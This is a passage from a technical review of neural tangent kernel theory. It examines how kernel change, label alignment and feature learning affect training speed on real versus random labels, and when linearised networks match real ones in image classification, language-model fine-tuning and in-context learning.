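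The order of learning is even easier to predict because it depends only on which eigenvalues are larger. In Basri and colleagues' experiment with two sine waves, the theory correctly predicted which wave the network would learn first but underestimated the ratio of the learning times by a factor of about 30.

The order is enough to explain why real labels take less time to fit than random ones. Explaining why random labels take about three times as long on CIFAR-10 requires accurate loss curves for both sets of labels. Lee and colleagues made their comparisons on true labels, which are the easier case because the parameters do not have to move as far. A network that stays close to its linearised model on true labels can therefore still depart from it on random ones.

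## How does the kernel change in practical training, and does that alter the speed gap?

Before the first training step, a network's kernel is the same whatever its labels are. In a network of practical width the kernel then changes, and the labels influence how. Chen, He and Su (2020) explain this in *Label-Aware Neural Tangent Kernel* with an equation for squared loss and very short steps:

rate of change of K(x, x′) = −(1/n) × the sum over training examples of K₃(x, x′, xᵢ) rᵢ

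Here rᵢ is the residual on example i, and K₃ measures how strongly a step on that example alters the kernel entry for x and x′. K₃ shrinks as the network gets wider, which is why the kernel stays fixed in the NTK limit. At ordinary widths, real and random labels soon produce different kernels because their residuals differ. This difference could widen or narrow the speed gap that the starting kernel predicts.

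Chen and colleagues also describe a case in which no fixed kernel works well. Suppose every photograph shows either a cat or a dog, and either a chair or a bench. Take one photograph of a dog with a chair and another of a dog with a bench. They have the same label if the task is to name the animal, but different labels if the task is to name the furniture. The starting kernel has the same value for this pair in both tasks, so it cannot suit both, while a kernel that changes with the labels can.

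### Measuring the change

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, compare the kernel matrices K and K′ from two moments in training:

kernel distance = 1 − (sum of KᵢⱼK′ᵢⱼ over all entries) / (‖K‖ ‖K′‖)

‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K. The distance is zero if K′ is a multiple of K, so growth in overall size does not affect it.

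Kernel distance shows that the kernel has changed but not whether the change suits the labels. For that, most studies use

alignment = yᵀKy / (‖K‖ ‖y‖²)

The alignment is 1 only if K is a multiple of yyᵀ, the matrix whose entry for two examples is the product of their labels. Writing pᵢ for the share of the labels' squared length along eigenvector i, the same quantity is

alignment = (sum of λᵢpᵢ) / √(sum of λᵢ²)

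In the ten-input example, suppose training adds 0.46yyᵀ to the kernel. This raises the entries for pairs with the same label and lowers those for pairs with different labels.

| | One label per cluster | Mixed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment before | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| Alignment after | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Kernel distance | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Alignment can also rise when the shares pᵢ stay the same. If the kernel value between the clusters is 0.5, labels of +1 on A and −1 on B lie along a direction with eigenvalue 2.1, while the constant direction has eigenvalue 7.1. Raising the 2.1 to 7.1 lifts the alignment from 0.28 to 0.71 without rotating any eigenvector. Doubling the whole kernel doubles the training speed at a given small learning rate but leaves all these measures unchanged, so any conclusion about speed also requires tracking the kernel's size.

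### Fast change, then slow change

Fort and colleagues trained a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs, using SGD with momentum. They measured how fast the kernel changed by taking the distance between kernels 0.4 epochs apart and dividing it by the time between them. The speed fell steeply during the first two or three epochs, then settled at a low but nonzero level. The same happened when they kept the learning rate constant, so their usual late cuts to it did not cause the slowdown. Wider residual networks and a simple convolutional network behaved similarly.

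Fort and colleagues then asked how soon the kernel becomes good enough to replace the network. They trained the network normally up to some epoch, linearised it around its current weights, and continued training only the linearised model. Linearising after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the test error from linearising at the start. Linearising after 30 to 90 epochs gave about the same error as 200 epochs of ordinary training. These figures slightly understate the linear model's error, because the team stopped its training at the point of lowest test error.

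Large training steps break the Taylor approximation, which could explain part of the difference between the linearised and the real network. To check this, Fort and colleagues also continued training the real network at a very low learning rate. It still beat the linear model if they switched to the low rate within the first few epochs, but not if they switched later. The early change in the kernel therefore matters even when the steps are tiny.

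These results cover only true labels, and they measure test error rather than training time. But the timing of the kernel's change is relevant to the speed gap. Attri and Guth's networks needed about 12 epochs to reach 95% accuracy on the true labels of CIFAR-10 and about 36 on random ones. If their kernels changed on a similar schedule, most of each run took place after the fastest change was over, with a kernel quite unlike the initial one.

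*Quantitative Understanding of PDF Fits and their Uncertainties* (Chiefa, Del Debbio and Kenway, 2025) found the same sequence in much smaller networks, used in particle physics to estimate how a proton's momentum is divided among its constituents. These networks have two hidden layers, with 25 and 20 tanh units. In a simplified version of the fit, using plain gradient descent, the kernel first changed substantially and then became roughly constant. A few large eigenvalues dominated throughout, but some that had started near zero grew, which let the networks fit patterns they previously could not fit. Once the kernel had settled, a closed formula described the rest of training. A linear description can therefore be accurate for a later stage of training even in a narrow network, if it uses the kernel from that stage.

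### Why the kernel turns towards the labels

The simplest network whose kernel changes is a two-layer network without a nonlinearity, f(x) = a·(Wx). Its output is a linear function of x, but the weights in W and a multiply each other, so its training is not linear. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, start from its kernel:

K(x, x′) = (Wx)·(Wx′) + ‖a‖² x·x′

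The first term comes from training *a*, and the second comes from training *W*. Only the first can come to favour some input directions over others.

Suppose the labels are y = s(β·x), where β has length 1 and s sets the size of the labels. Suppose also that the inputs are whitened, meaning that they vary equally in every direction, and that the weights start very small. The output is then close to zero and the residual is close to −y. Under gradient descent with very short steps,

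rate of change of W = s aβᵀ, and rate of change of a = s Wβ

Every row of W moves along β. The part of W along β makes a grow, and a makes that part of W grow, so both increase exponentially. The other parts of W keep their tiny starting values. Before long, W is close to aβᵀ and the kernel is close to

‖a‖² [(β·x)(β·x′) + x·x′]

On the training inputs, the first term is a multiple of yyᵀ. The kernel has aligned with the labels because the hidden units have aligned with the one input direction that predicts those labels.

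The kernel's turn toward the labels has a modest effect by itself. With whitened inputs and one hidden layer, the labels have twice the eigenvalue of any other linear pattern. With L hidden layers, every layer above the first adds its own copy of the label term, so the ratio becomes L + 1. Shan and Bordelon (2021), in *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training*, predicted that deeper networks align more strongly and confirmed it in ReLU networks.

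Atanasov and colleagues use the term "silent alignment" for cases where the kernel finishes turning before the loss noticeably falls. If σ sets the size of the starting weights, the turn takes a time of order 1/s, while the loss begins to fall only after a time of order (1/s) ln(s/σ²). With s = 1, reducing σ from 0.1 to 0.01 doubles the logarithm from 4.6 to 9.2 but doesn't change the time for the turn. Afterwards the kernel grows without turning further, so the trained network makes the same predictions as kernel regression with the final kernel.

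They tested this on 1,000 whitened images of zeros and ones from MNIST, using a two-layer ReLU network. The alignment settled at around time 50, before the loss and the kernel's size began to change at around time 300. Regression with the final kernel reproduced the network's predictions on test digits, while regression with the starting kernel did not. The effect also appeared on whitened CIFAR-10 images, including in a residual network trained with Adam. It was weaker on unwhitened images, which vary far more in some directions than in others. On those images, the kernel's eigenvectors have to keep rotating while the loss falls.

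Shan and Bordelon measured how the change in the kernel's structure affects training speed. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 500 ReLUs to tell odd from even MNIST digits, and compared its loss with the loss predicted by its starting kernel. The network trained much faster than predicted. Growth in the kernel's size explained only part of the difference. The network still trained faster after they scaled the starting kernel up to the final kernel's size, so the rest must come from the change in structure.

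They then varied how much the kernel could change in a wide residual network trained on 100 CIFAR-10 images. Dividing the output by a constant γ and multiplying the learning rate by γ² keeps the initial speed of training the same but makes the kernel change faster. The loss curves started out alike for all values of γ, but the loss then fell faster with larger γ as the kernel aligned with the labels.

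### The edge of stability

Larger learning rates rotate the kernel further. With a fixed kernel, full-batch gradient descent is stable if the kernel's largest eigenvalue is below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. In practice, that eigenvalue changes during training. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) tracked the sharpness of the loss, which is the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives. For squared loss, the sharpness nearly equals the kernel's largest eigenvalue, divided by n if the loss averages over the n examples.

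The sharpness rose during training until it reached 2/η, then hovered there. With a learning rate η of 0.5, it would stop rising at about 4. From then on the loss went up and down from step to step while still falling over longer periods. A linearised model could not do this, because its sharpness never changes. In a real network, the oscillation brings the sharpness down again. According to *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026), a 2023 proof traced this feedback to the third-order terms of the loss's Taylor expansion. A small enough learning rate avoids this behaviour, but the 2021 paper describes it as the rule for standard networks on CIFAR-10.

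Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied how the eigenvectors change at this stage. They trained a four-layer network on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. Each run started from the same weights, used a different learning rate and stopped at roughly the same loss. Larger learning rates produced higher alignment, with more of the labels' squared length on the leading eigenvectors. A small vision transformer gave the same result.

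The alignment rose mainly while the sharpness was falling. In one stretch of the four-layer network's training, the alignment increased by 0.057 over the 12 steps in which the sharpness fell and decreased by 0.015 over the 36 steps in which the sharpness rose. For the transformer, the alignment increased by 0.021 over 55 steps of falling sharpness and decreased by 0.010 over 240 steps of rising sharpness.

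Jiang and colleagues explain the connection with the two-layer linear network. Once its weights have turned, its training outputs are cv, where c is the size of the output weights and v is a vector with one entry per example. The kernel matrix is

K = c²G + vvᵀ

where G contains the dot products between the inputs. When the network fits its labels, v = y/c, so K = c²G + yyᵀ/c². If the outputs oscillate along the leading eigenvector of G, then v and the error oscillate together, and their product is positive on average. The gradient step for c depends on this product and makes c smaller. A smaller c shrinks the input part of the kernel and enlarges the label part.

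Suppose y is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue 1 and squared length 10, and the leading eigenvector of G has eigenvalue 100. With c² = 1, the kernel's eigenvalues are 100 along the leading input direction and 11 along the labels. With c² = 0.5, they are 50 and 20.5, so halving the sharpness almost doubles the speed at which the network fits y.

### Cases in which alignment hardly changes

Other experiments found little sign of such a turn. Marreddy and Liu computed the kernel once, before training, and their formula still followed the loss for 200 steps. In *Beyond Scaling Curves*, Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025) tracked the kernels of fully connected networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The eigenvectors rotated quickly at first and then more slowly, but they reported that label alignment "only barely changes". The eigenvalues grew, and for much of training their total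 became concentrated in fewer directions.

The choice of measure alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Nikolaou and colleagues used ten-class labels without subtracting their mean, so part of what they measured is the constant pattern, which has little to do with the classes. But Shan and Bordelon used the same formula on two-class labels and saw a large rise. Baratin, George and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment*, also found a rise with ten classes. They subtracted the mean from the kernel's features, but report similar results without this step.

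The training settings differ more. When Nikolaou and colleagues varied the width, they trained on only 100 images, using Adam with full batches. They set the learning rate low enough that the test loss took 400 to 1,000 epochs to reach its minimum. They computed the kernel on 128 test images, which a network trained on so few examples may not separate well. When they varied the amount of data, they used networks with only eight units per layer. Marreddy and Liu's runs were short and used a low learning rate.

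In *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, Wang, Engel and colleagues (2023) showed how much such settings can matter. They trained a network of 1,500 hidden units on 2,000 synthetic examples, always from the same starting weights. Under SGD with a learning rate of 0.1, the kernel's spectrum stayed essentially the same. At a learning rate of 22, one eigenvalue separated from the rest, and its eigenvector matched the function that had generated the labels. Adam changed the spectrum even more. These results and the learning-rate experiments of Jiang and colleagues make the settings the more likely reason for the disagreement. They also mean that alignment measured at one learning rate is a poor guide to training at another.

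### Strong patterns first, without a fixed kernel

Even when the kernel changes this much, a network can fit its labels in a predictable order, as deep linear networks do. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, found formulas for the whole course of these networks' training. The review *Neural networks* (2023) summarises their result as showing that the network learns the correlations between inputs and labels one pattern at a time.

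For a single pattern in a two-layer network, let s be the strength of the correlation in the data and u the strength the network has learned so far. The network's strength is a product of two weights, one from each layer. If the two start equal, then u = w², each weight w grows at the rate w(s − u), and

rate of change of u = 2u(s − u)

The factor 2u is the kernel, which starts small and grows as the network learns. The time needed to get from a starting value u₀ to a fraction φ of s is

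(1/2s) × ln[φ(s − u₀) / ((1 − φ)u₀)]

In a linear model with one layer and whitened inputs, the kernel is fixed and u grows at the rate s − u. It learns the same fraction of every pattern in the same time, however strong the pattern is. With u₀ = 0.001, the times are:

| Fraction learned | One layer, any strength | Two layers, s = 1 | Two layers, s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 2.4 | 12 |
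| 50% | 0.7 | 3.5 | 23 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 5.8 | 46 |

The two-layer network takes eight times as long to learn 99% of the weaker pattern as it does to learn 99% of the stronger one. Under the starting kernel, both patterns would be learned at the same speed, so the whole difference comes from the change in the kernel.

Random labels correspond to a weak pattern. For 10,000 whitened inputs with 100 coordinates, labels from a linear function of unit size have a correlation of strength 1 with the inputs. Random coin-toss labels have an accidental correlation of about √(100/10,000) = 0.1. This comparison covers only the part of the labels that a linear network can fit, which is all of the squared length for the linear labels and about 1% for the random ones.

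The formula also produces a delay. Saxe and colleagues describe long plateaus in the error followed by rapid drops, with longer plateaus for weaker patterns. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar delay before the loss fell on random labels, which a fixed kernel cannot explain. A kernel that starts small and grows can produce such a delay, although the networks in Zhang's experiments were far from linear and did not start with tiny weights.

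### Does the change widen the gap?

A different toy model gives the opposite answer. Shan and Bordelon supposed that the features behind the kernel could move freely in whatever way speeds up training most. The kernel then ends up as K₀ + γyyᵀ, where K₀ is the starting kernel and γ sets how fast the features move. This works for any labels, including random ones. If the labels lie along a single eigenvector of K₀ with eigenvalue λ, the fitting rate rises from λ to λ + g, where g = γ‖y‖². For the fast and slow eigenvalues of the ten-input example, their equations give these times to reach 1% error:

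| Final gain g | Fast direction, λ = 4.6 | Slow direction, λ = 0.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed kernel) | 1.0 | 46 | 46 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 5.3 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 1.9 |

The same gain makes a bigger difference to a slow direction than to a fast one, so the gap narrows. In a real network, this depends on whether the kernel can align with random labels as easily as with real ones. The linear network's kernel cannot, because the hidden units can align only with directions in the input, and no such direction predicts random labels well.

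Training on random labels changes a network in useful ways. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained networks on randomly labelled photographs, then on different photographs with either real or random labels. The pretrained networks generally learned the new labels faster than networks starting from scratch, even after allowing for the change in the size of their weights, though specialisation in the later layers could sometimes hide this benefit. The old labels had nothing to do with the new images, so the networks must have learned something about the images themselves. Maennel and colleagues show that the principal components of the weights line up with those of the data.

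The reason is simple to see in a linear first layer. The first training steps move its weights along the average of yᵢxᵢ over the training examples. With coin-toss labels, this average points in a random direction, but its component along an input direction with variance 9 is typically three times as large as along one with variance 1. The weights therefore grow most along the directions in which the images vary most. Such changes can speed up training on random labels without the kernel aligning with those labels in particular.

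Baratin and colleagues made the closest comparison between true and random labels by training VGG19, a 19-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with different shares of random labels. By the time the network reached 100% training accuracy, the kernel's average eigenvalue had grown more than a hundredfold. They measured how concentrated the spectrum was by its effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that account for most of the sum of the eigenvalues. It is about 3 for the ten-input example. With true labels, the effective rank fell to less than a tenth of its starting value early in training. With half the labels random, it fell to less than a fifth, then rose again as the network began to fit the noise.

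When many training labels were random, the kernel also aligned much better with the true labels of test images than with the training labels. In a separate experiment, Baratin and colleagues trained a six-layer network on 10,000 correctly labelled MNIST digits and 1,000 digits with random labels. The alignment rose faster on the correctly labelled digits and reached a higher value. The alignment was stronger in deeper networks, and in VGG19 it was also stronger with a higher learning rate.

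These results support the linear network's prediction over the one from freely moving features. The kernel aligns more readily with real labels than with random ones, so its change probably widens the speed gap early in training. But the kernel also grows, and a larger kernel speeds up learning in every direction. A network trained on random labels spends more of its training with this larger kernel, which should shorten the slow final part and make up some of the lost time.

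None of these studies measured the net effect of kernel change on the threefold ratio. That would require timing the training of both a network and its linearised model, each on true and random labels. Shan and Bordelon compared the network with its starting kernel, but only on true labels. Baratin and colleagues varied the labels but did not train the linearised model.

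## On which tasks does the linearised network match the real one?

A linearised network can match the real one on some tasks and do much worse on others. It usually does worse on image classification when training starts from random weights, but does well when there are few training examples or when the network has already learned a related task. A gap in how fast the two models fit their training labels counts against the NTK account of training speed, but a gap in test accuracy alone does not, because speed depends only on the kernel values between training inputs.

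### Image classification from random weights

Chizat and colleagues moved VGG-11, an 11-layer convolutional network, gradually into the lazy regime on CIFAR-10. They subtracted the network's initial output, so that its output started at zero, and multiplied the result by a constant a, which they varied from 1 to 10 million. Test accuracy dropped sharply as a grew and then levelled off, as expected once the network trains like its linearised model.

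They then tried to improve the lazy networks by widening them, using eight times the usual number of channels for VGG-11 and seven times for ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network. When a was 10 million, the ReLU units were active on the same inputs after training as before.

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, ordinary training | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
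| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet-18, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |

Simpler linear methods had done much better than the lazy networks. One that used random features had reached 84.2%.

The training accuracies are the more serious problem for an explanation of speed. A linearised model with far more parameters than examples should be able to fit every label eventually, yet these models had fitted only about 60% of them when training stopped. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to the wide spread of the eigenvalues, which left the slow directions largely unfitted. The ordinary networks fitted nearly all the same labels, so they learn real labels much faster than their starting kernels predict. The experiment does not show how much faster, because the lazy and ordinary runs used different learning rates and had no common stopping point.

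In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) removed the effect of limited training time from the comparison. They found an efficient way to compute the exact kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network, then used it for kernel regression on all of CIFAR-10. Kernel regression corresponds to training a linearised model forever, so the model fits even the directions it learns slowly. They compared it with networks of the same design with 1,024 channels, trained using squared loss and no data augmentation.

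Half of the designs had global average pooling, which averages each channel over all positions in the image before the output layer. The test accuracies were:

| Layers | Network, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Network, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0% | 64.5% | 63.8% | 70.5% |
| 4 | 60.2% | 65.5% | 80.9% | 75.9% |
| 6 | 64.1% | 66.0% | 83.8% | 76.7% |
| 11 | 69.5% | 65.9% | 82.9% | 77.4% |
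| 21 | 75.6% | 64.1% | 83.3% | 77.1% |

The best kernel reached 77.4% accuracy, about 5.5 percentage points below the corresponding network, but kernels beat their networks in several of the shallower designs. Without pooling, extra depth raised the networks' accuracy by more than 15 points but did not improve the kernels'. Pooling helped both, which suggests that a network's starting kernel already has some of the properties that make the network good at images.

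The infinite-width kernel also outperforms the starting kernel of a network of ordinary size. Arora and colleagues found that using the random starting features of networks with 128 channels could lower accuracy by about 5 percentage points, even for telling airplanes from cars. Noise in the random weights may therefore partly explain why linearised networks perform poorly.

These results come from networks of 2019, which were much weaker than current image classifiers. The comparison by Arora and colleagues also left out batch normalisation, a rescaling of each layer's values that practical networks of the time relied on. In their review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng (2026) credit the kernel limit with sharp predictions for wide networks, but describe the main effort in theory as having shifted to networks whose features change during training.

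### Labels that depend on a few directions

On some tasks, a fixed kernel provably does worse than the real network. Suppose each input x has d coordinates, but its label depends only on u·x, its position along a single direction u. This direction could be one of the coordinates, such as the brightness of one pixel. Knowing u would reduce the task to an easy problem with one variable.

Rotating all the inputs together preserves their lengths and dot products, so it leaves the NTK of a fully connected network unchanged. The kernel therefore has no bias towards u over any other direction, and training cannot change this if the kernel stays fixed.

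For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in 100 dimensions, there are 171,600 independent harmonics of degree 3, all with the same eigenvalue. By the average-case theory of kernel regression, the model recovers the same share of each one, and the shares of all patterns add up to the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples, the share is therefore at most 10,000/171,600, or about 6%. If the true function is a single degree-3 harmonic that depends only on u·x, the squared test error is at least 89% of the error from always predicting zero. Nearly all of the model's capacity goes to the other 171,599 harmonics, which are absent from the labels.

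Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, compared this with a network that learns features. Their inputs are Gaussian, and their labels are a polynomial of degree p in r unknown directions, plus noise. A fixed kernel needs about dᵖ examples, a bound they take from earlier work by Ghorbani and colleagues. For a two-layer ReLU network, they proved that about

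d²r + drᵖ

examples are enough. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so only the growth from row to row means much.

| Coordinates d | Relevant directions r | Degree p | Fixed kernel | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3 | 1 million | 10,100 |
| 100 | 3 | 4 | 100 million | 38,100 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 4 | 1 trillion | 3.1 million |

The network learns the relevant directions in its first gradient step. Before training, Damian and colleagues subtract the best constant and linear fit from the labels. They start the network at an output of zero and take one large step on the first-layer weights, with just enough weight decay to cancel the random starting values. This leaves only the gradient for each starting weight vector w, which is mostly proportional to Hw, where H is the matrix of the true function's second derivatives, averaged over the inputs.

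If the true function is (u·x)² − 1, then H = 2uuᵀ and Hw = 2(u·w)u. After the step, the weight vector points along u or −u, whatever direction w started in. The step requires estimating a d × d matrix from the examples, which is why the formula contains d². Each hidden unit then computes a ReLU of u·x plus a bias. With random biases, a weighted sum of these units can approximate any reasonable function of u·x, so training the second layer is enough.

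In practice, the first layer does not stop training after one step, as it does in this method. The method also works only if H reveals every relevant direction. For the function (u·x)³ − 3(u·x), the second derivatives average to zero, so the step does not find u. Damian and colleagues proved a lower bound for functions of this kind. Heuristically, the bound implies that gradient descent needs at least about d^(p/2) examples for some polynomials in a single direction. That is still far fewer than dᵖ, but it means that feature learning does not make every such label easy.

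The separation concerns test error, but the same eigenvalues also determine training speed. As Misiakiewicz and Montanari explain, with n examples the kernel matrix has one eigenvalue of order n, d eigenvalues of order n/d, about d²/2 of order n/d², and so on. If n lies well between dˡ and dˡ⁺¹, this sequence stops at degree l, and the remaining eigenvalues are of order 1. Random labels and labels given by a harmonic of degree l + 1 both lie almost entirely along the eigenvectors of these remaining eigenvalues.

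With a fixed kernel, such labels should therefore take about as long to fit as random ones, even though they follow a simple rule. But the network of Damian and colleagues can fit them closely after its first step with only about rᵖ hidden units, which can be far fewer than the number of examples. A network that small cannot fit random labels. For labels like these, any difference in speed has to come from the change in the kernel. Whether the labels of photographs contain much structure of this kind is an empirical question.

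### The same images with different labels

Comparing two datasets changes both the images and the labels. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, kept the CIFAR-10 images and changed only the labels. They computed the eigenfunctions of each network's starting kernel and labelled every image +1 or −1 according to the sign of one eigenfunction. Keeping only the sign loses some of the pattern, but if the eigenfunction's values are roughly Gaussian, about 64% of the label vector's squared length still lies along the eigenfunction.

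They trained several architectures and the linearised version of each on these labels for 100 epochs, using SGD with momentum. Validation accuracy fell steadily as the eigenfunction's eigenvalue decreased, for both the networks and their linearised versions.

Training speed followed the same order. When the labels came from an eigenfunction with a smaller eigenvalue, a ResNet-18 needed more steps to reduce its training loss to 0.01, and its weights moved farther. This is some of the most direct evidence for the NTK account of speed, because the images, network and training method were the same each time. The starting kernel's eigenvalues gave the correct ranking of a practical network's training times, even though the network's own kernel changed during training.

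The linearised models were more accurate than the real networks. The result is less surprising given that the labels came from the linearised models' own kernel, but it shows that a real network does not always have the advantage.

The advantage went the other way when Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used linear labels, which depend on which side of a plane the input lies. A convolutional network's kernel does not treat all input directions alike, so some planes are easier to learn than others. The alignment of a plane at right angles to the unit vector u is

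‖Mu‖²

where M is the average matrix of mixed derivatives of the output, with respect to one parameter and one input coordinate. The convolutional networks did better on planes with higher alignment, as the kernel predicted. On these labels, however, they were far more accurate than their linearised versions.

A more natural task was to separate the first five classes of CIFAR-10 from the rest. Some of the networks beat their linearised versions by a wide margin, but mostly when the training set was large. With few examples, a network can fit the labels without moving far from its starting weights, so the tangent approximation stays accurate.

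The real networks also consistently reached a training loss near zero much faster than the linearised ones. To find out why, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained three models on labels from the 400th eigenfunction: a ResNet-18, its linearised version, and a linear model that used the ResNet's kernel from the end of training. The third model also learned much faster than the linearised network. Since the two linear models differed only in their kernels, the change in the kernel must account for the extra speed.

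For labels from this eigenfunction, the faster kernel generalised worse to new images than the starting one, even after only a few epochs of ordinary training. On the five-classes-against-five task, the change in the kernel greatly improved test accuracy for some networks. Adapting the kernel to the training labels can therefore speed up training whether or not it helps on new data.

Overall, the starting kernel predicted the correct order of training times, but the predicted times were much too long. The predicted ratio between the times for real and random labels would still be correct if the change in the kernel shortened every training time by the same factor, but these experiments don't show that it did.

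### Fine-tuning language models

Fine-tuning means taking a network already trained on a large dataset and training it further on a new task, often with few examples. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested whether a fixed kernel can describe fine-tuning. They used RoBERTa-base, a language model trained to fill in missing words, and 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per class.

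They turned each task into filling in a blank. To classify a film review, for example, one can add "It was" and a blank to the end, then compare the model's outputs for "great" and "terrible". They computed the kernel from the derivatives of these outputs at the pretrained weights, and compared kernel regression with ordinary fine-tuning.

By their count, the kernel solved 12 of the 14 tasks, which means that it consistently reached at least 90% of the score from fine-tuning. Elsewhere they give a count of 10 for tasks on which the kernel came within 10% of fine-tuning at both dataset sizes. These are four of the results with 64 examples per class and SGD:

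| Task | Fine-tuning | Fixed kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Topic of news articles (AG News) | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% |

Because a good score from the kernel does not prove that fine-tuning was lazy, Malladi and colleagues also checked whether the linearised model, evaluated at the fine-tuned weights, kept at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and whether the kernel had stayed roughly the same. Eight tasks consistently passed all the tests. But the thresholds were generous and allowed an average relative change in the kernel of up to 2, enough for a typical entry to triple.

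The prompt mattered a great deal. On six of the tasks, the researchers also tried the more traditional method of adding a new output layer instead of a prompt. Without a prompt, the kernel fell up to 16 points behind fine-tuning on tasks where the gap with one was only 3 points. They suspect bad prompts also explain the failures in the table. The prompt for TREC was just a colon, and the one for SNLI produced ungrammatical sentences for some of the labels.

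Adam and SGD gave scores within 4 points of each other. Malladi and colleagues derived a kernel for Adam that replaces some of the derivatives with their signs, to match the nearly equal steps that Adam takes early in training. This kernel did about as well as the ordinary one on most tasks.

The study compares scores and kernels before and after fine-tuning, not loss curves, so it does not test whether the kernel predicts training speed. The kernel solved the AG News task even though fine-tuning with Adam was not lazy, apparently because the learning rate that gave the best accuracy was too large.

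### Why pretraining can make a fixed kernel good enough

Pretraining helps the linearised network match the real one partly because the network's outputs start closer to the target. Chizat and colleagues' measure of laziness, κ, which is lower when training is lazier, is proportional to the distance between the starting outputs and the target. If a language model already fills in the blank correctly most of the time, that distance is small and the weights need to change only a little.

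Malladi and colleagues proved a version of this for very wide networks. They assume that, given a suitable prompt, the pretrained model's error on every example of the new task shrinks to zero as the width grows, and they show that fine-tuning then becomes lazy in the same limit. A new, untrained output layer violates the assumption because its starting error does not shrink, which is consistent with the poor results without prompts.

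But starting close to the goal cannot fully explain where the kernel succeeds. The kernel solved two of the sentence-pair tasks, QNLI and RTE, on which RoBERTa did little better than chance before fine-tuning. It failed on SNLI and a similar task, MNLI, even though RoBERTa started well above chance on both. Malladi and colleagues call this a mystery.

Another reason is that a pretrained network's features may already suit the new task. The two-layer network of Damian and colleagues is an example. Suppose the new labels are a different polynomial, of degree p, in the same r directions. Freezing the first layer after pretraining and training only the second gives a linear model with a fixed kernel, but its features depend only on the relevant directions, so it needs about rᵖ examples regardless of the input dimension. With three directions and degree 4, that is about 81 examples, ignoring constant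 factors. A kernel with random features would need about 100 million in 100 dimensions.

In this case, the feature learning happened earlier, during pretraining. The original network needed about d²r examples to find the directions, and only later tasks that share those directions benefit.

Small training sets favour fixed kernels even without pretraining, and the language experiments use both small training sets and pretrained models. Malladi and colleagues cite earlier work in which NTKs did well on datasets of a few hundred examples but fell behind on standard ones. They also cite experiments by Wei and colleagues on pretrained image networks, where kernel regression came within 6 points of fine-tuning. The sharp drop without a prompt suggests that small training sets alone do not explain the kernel's success on language tasks.

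### Learning a task from examples in the input

Language models can also pick up a task from a few examples in their input without changing their weights, which is called in-context learning. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, showed that a fixed kernel, which learns no features, can do a simple version of this.

The task is linear regression. Each input contains L example pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), followed by a new vector x. Each yᵢ equals β·xᵢ plus a little noise, where β is a hidden task vector, and the model has to predict β·x. During training, β always comes from a fixed list of T vectors. The test is whether the model can predict β·x when β is not on the list.

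The best strategy on the training tasks is to work out which β on the list fits the examples, which fails for a new one. A strategy that works for any β is to estimate it from the examples, and a simple formula comes close:

prediction = constant × (sum of yᵢxᵢ)·x

If the inputs were single numbers equal to +1 or −1, each product yᵢxᵢ would equal β apart from the noise, so the average of these products would be a good estimate of β. Each term in the formula multiplies three of the input numbers, so the formula is a polynomial of degree 3. Picking the right β from a list requires higher degrees.

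A kernel that depends only on lengths and dot products learns low-degree terms first, so it finds the general formula before it memorises the list of training tasks. Turnbull and Simon calculated that it needs about L²d²/2 training inputs to find the formula, or roughly 600 for seven examples in five dimensions. With fewer inputs, it predicts with the average of the training tasks. With many more, it begins to favour the tasks on the list, and its error on new tasks rises again.

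This sequence appeared in random-feature networks that trained lazily. In one run, the error on new tasks was lowest at around a million training inputs and was rising again after ten million. Another run used just four training tasks in three dimensions, chosen to have an average of zero and equal spread in every direction. The network learned to solve new tasks almost perfectly and had not memorised the four tasks after a billion inputs.

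Turnbull and Simon show that in-context learning doesn't always require feature learning, though they accept that feature learning makes it more efficient. Their result covers linear regression with Gaussian inputs, not language.

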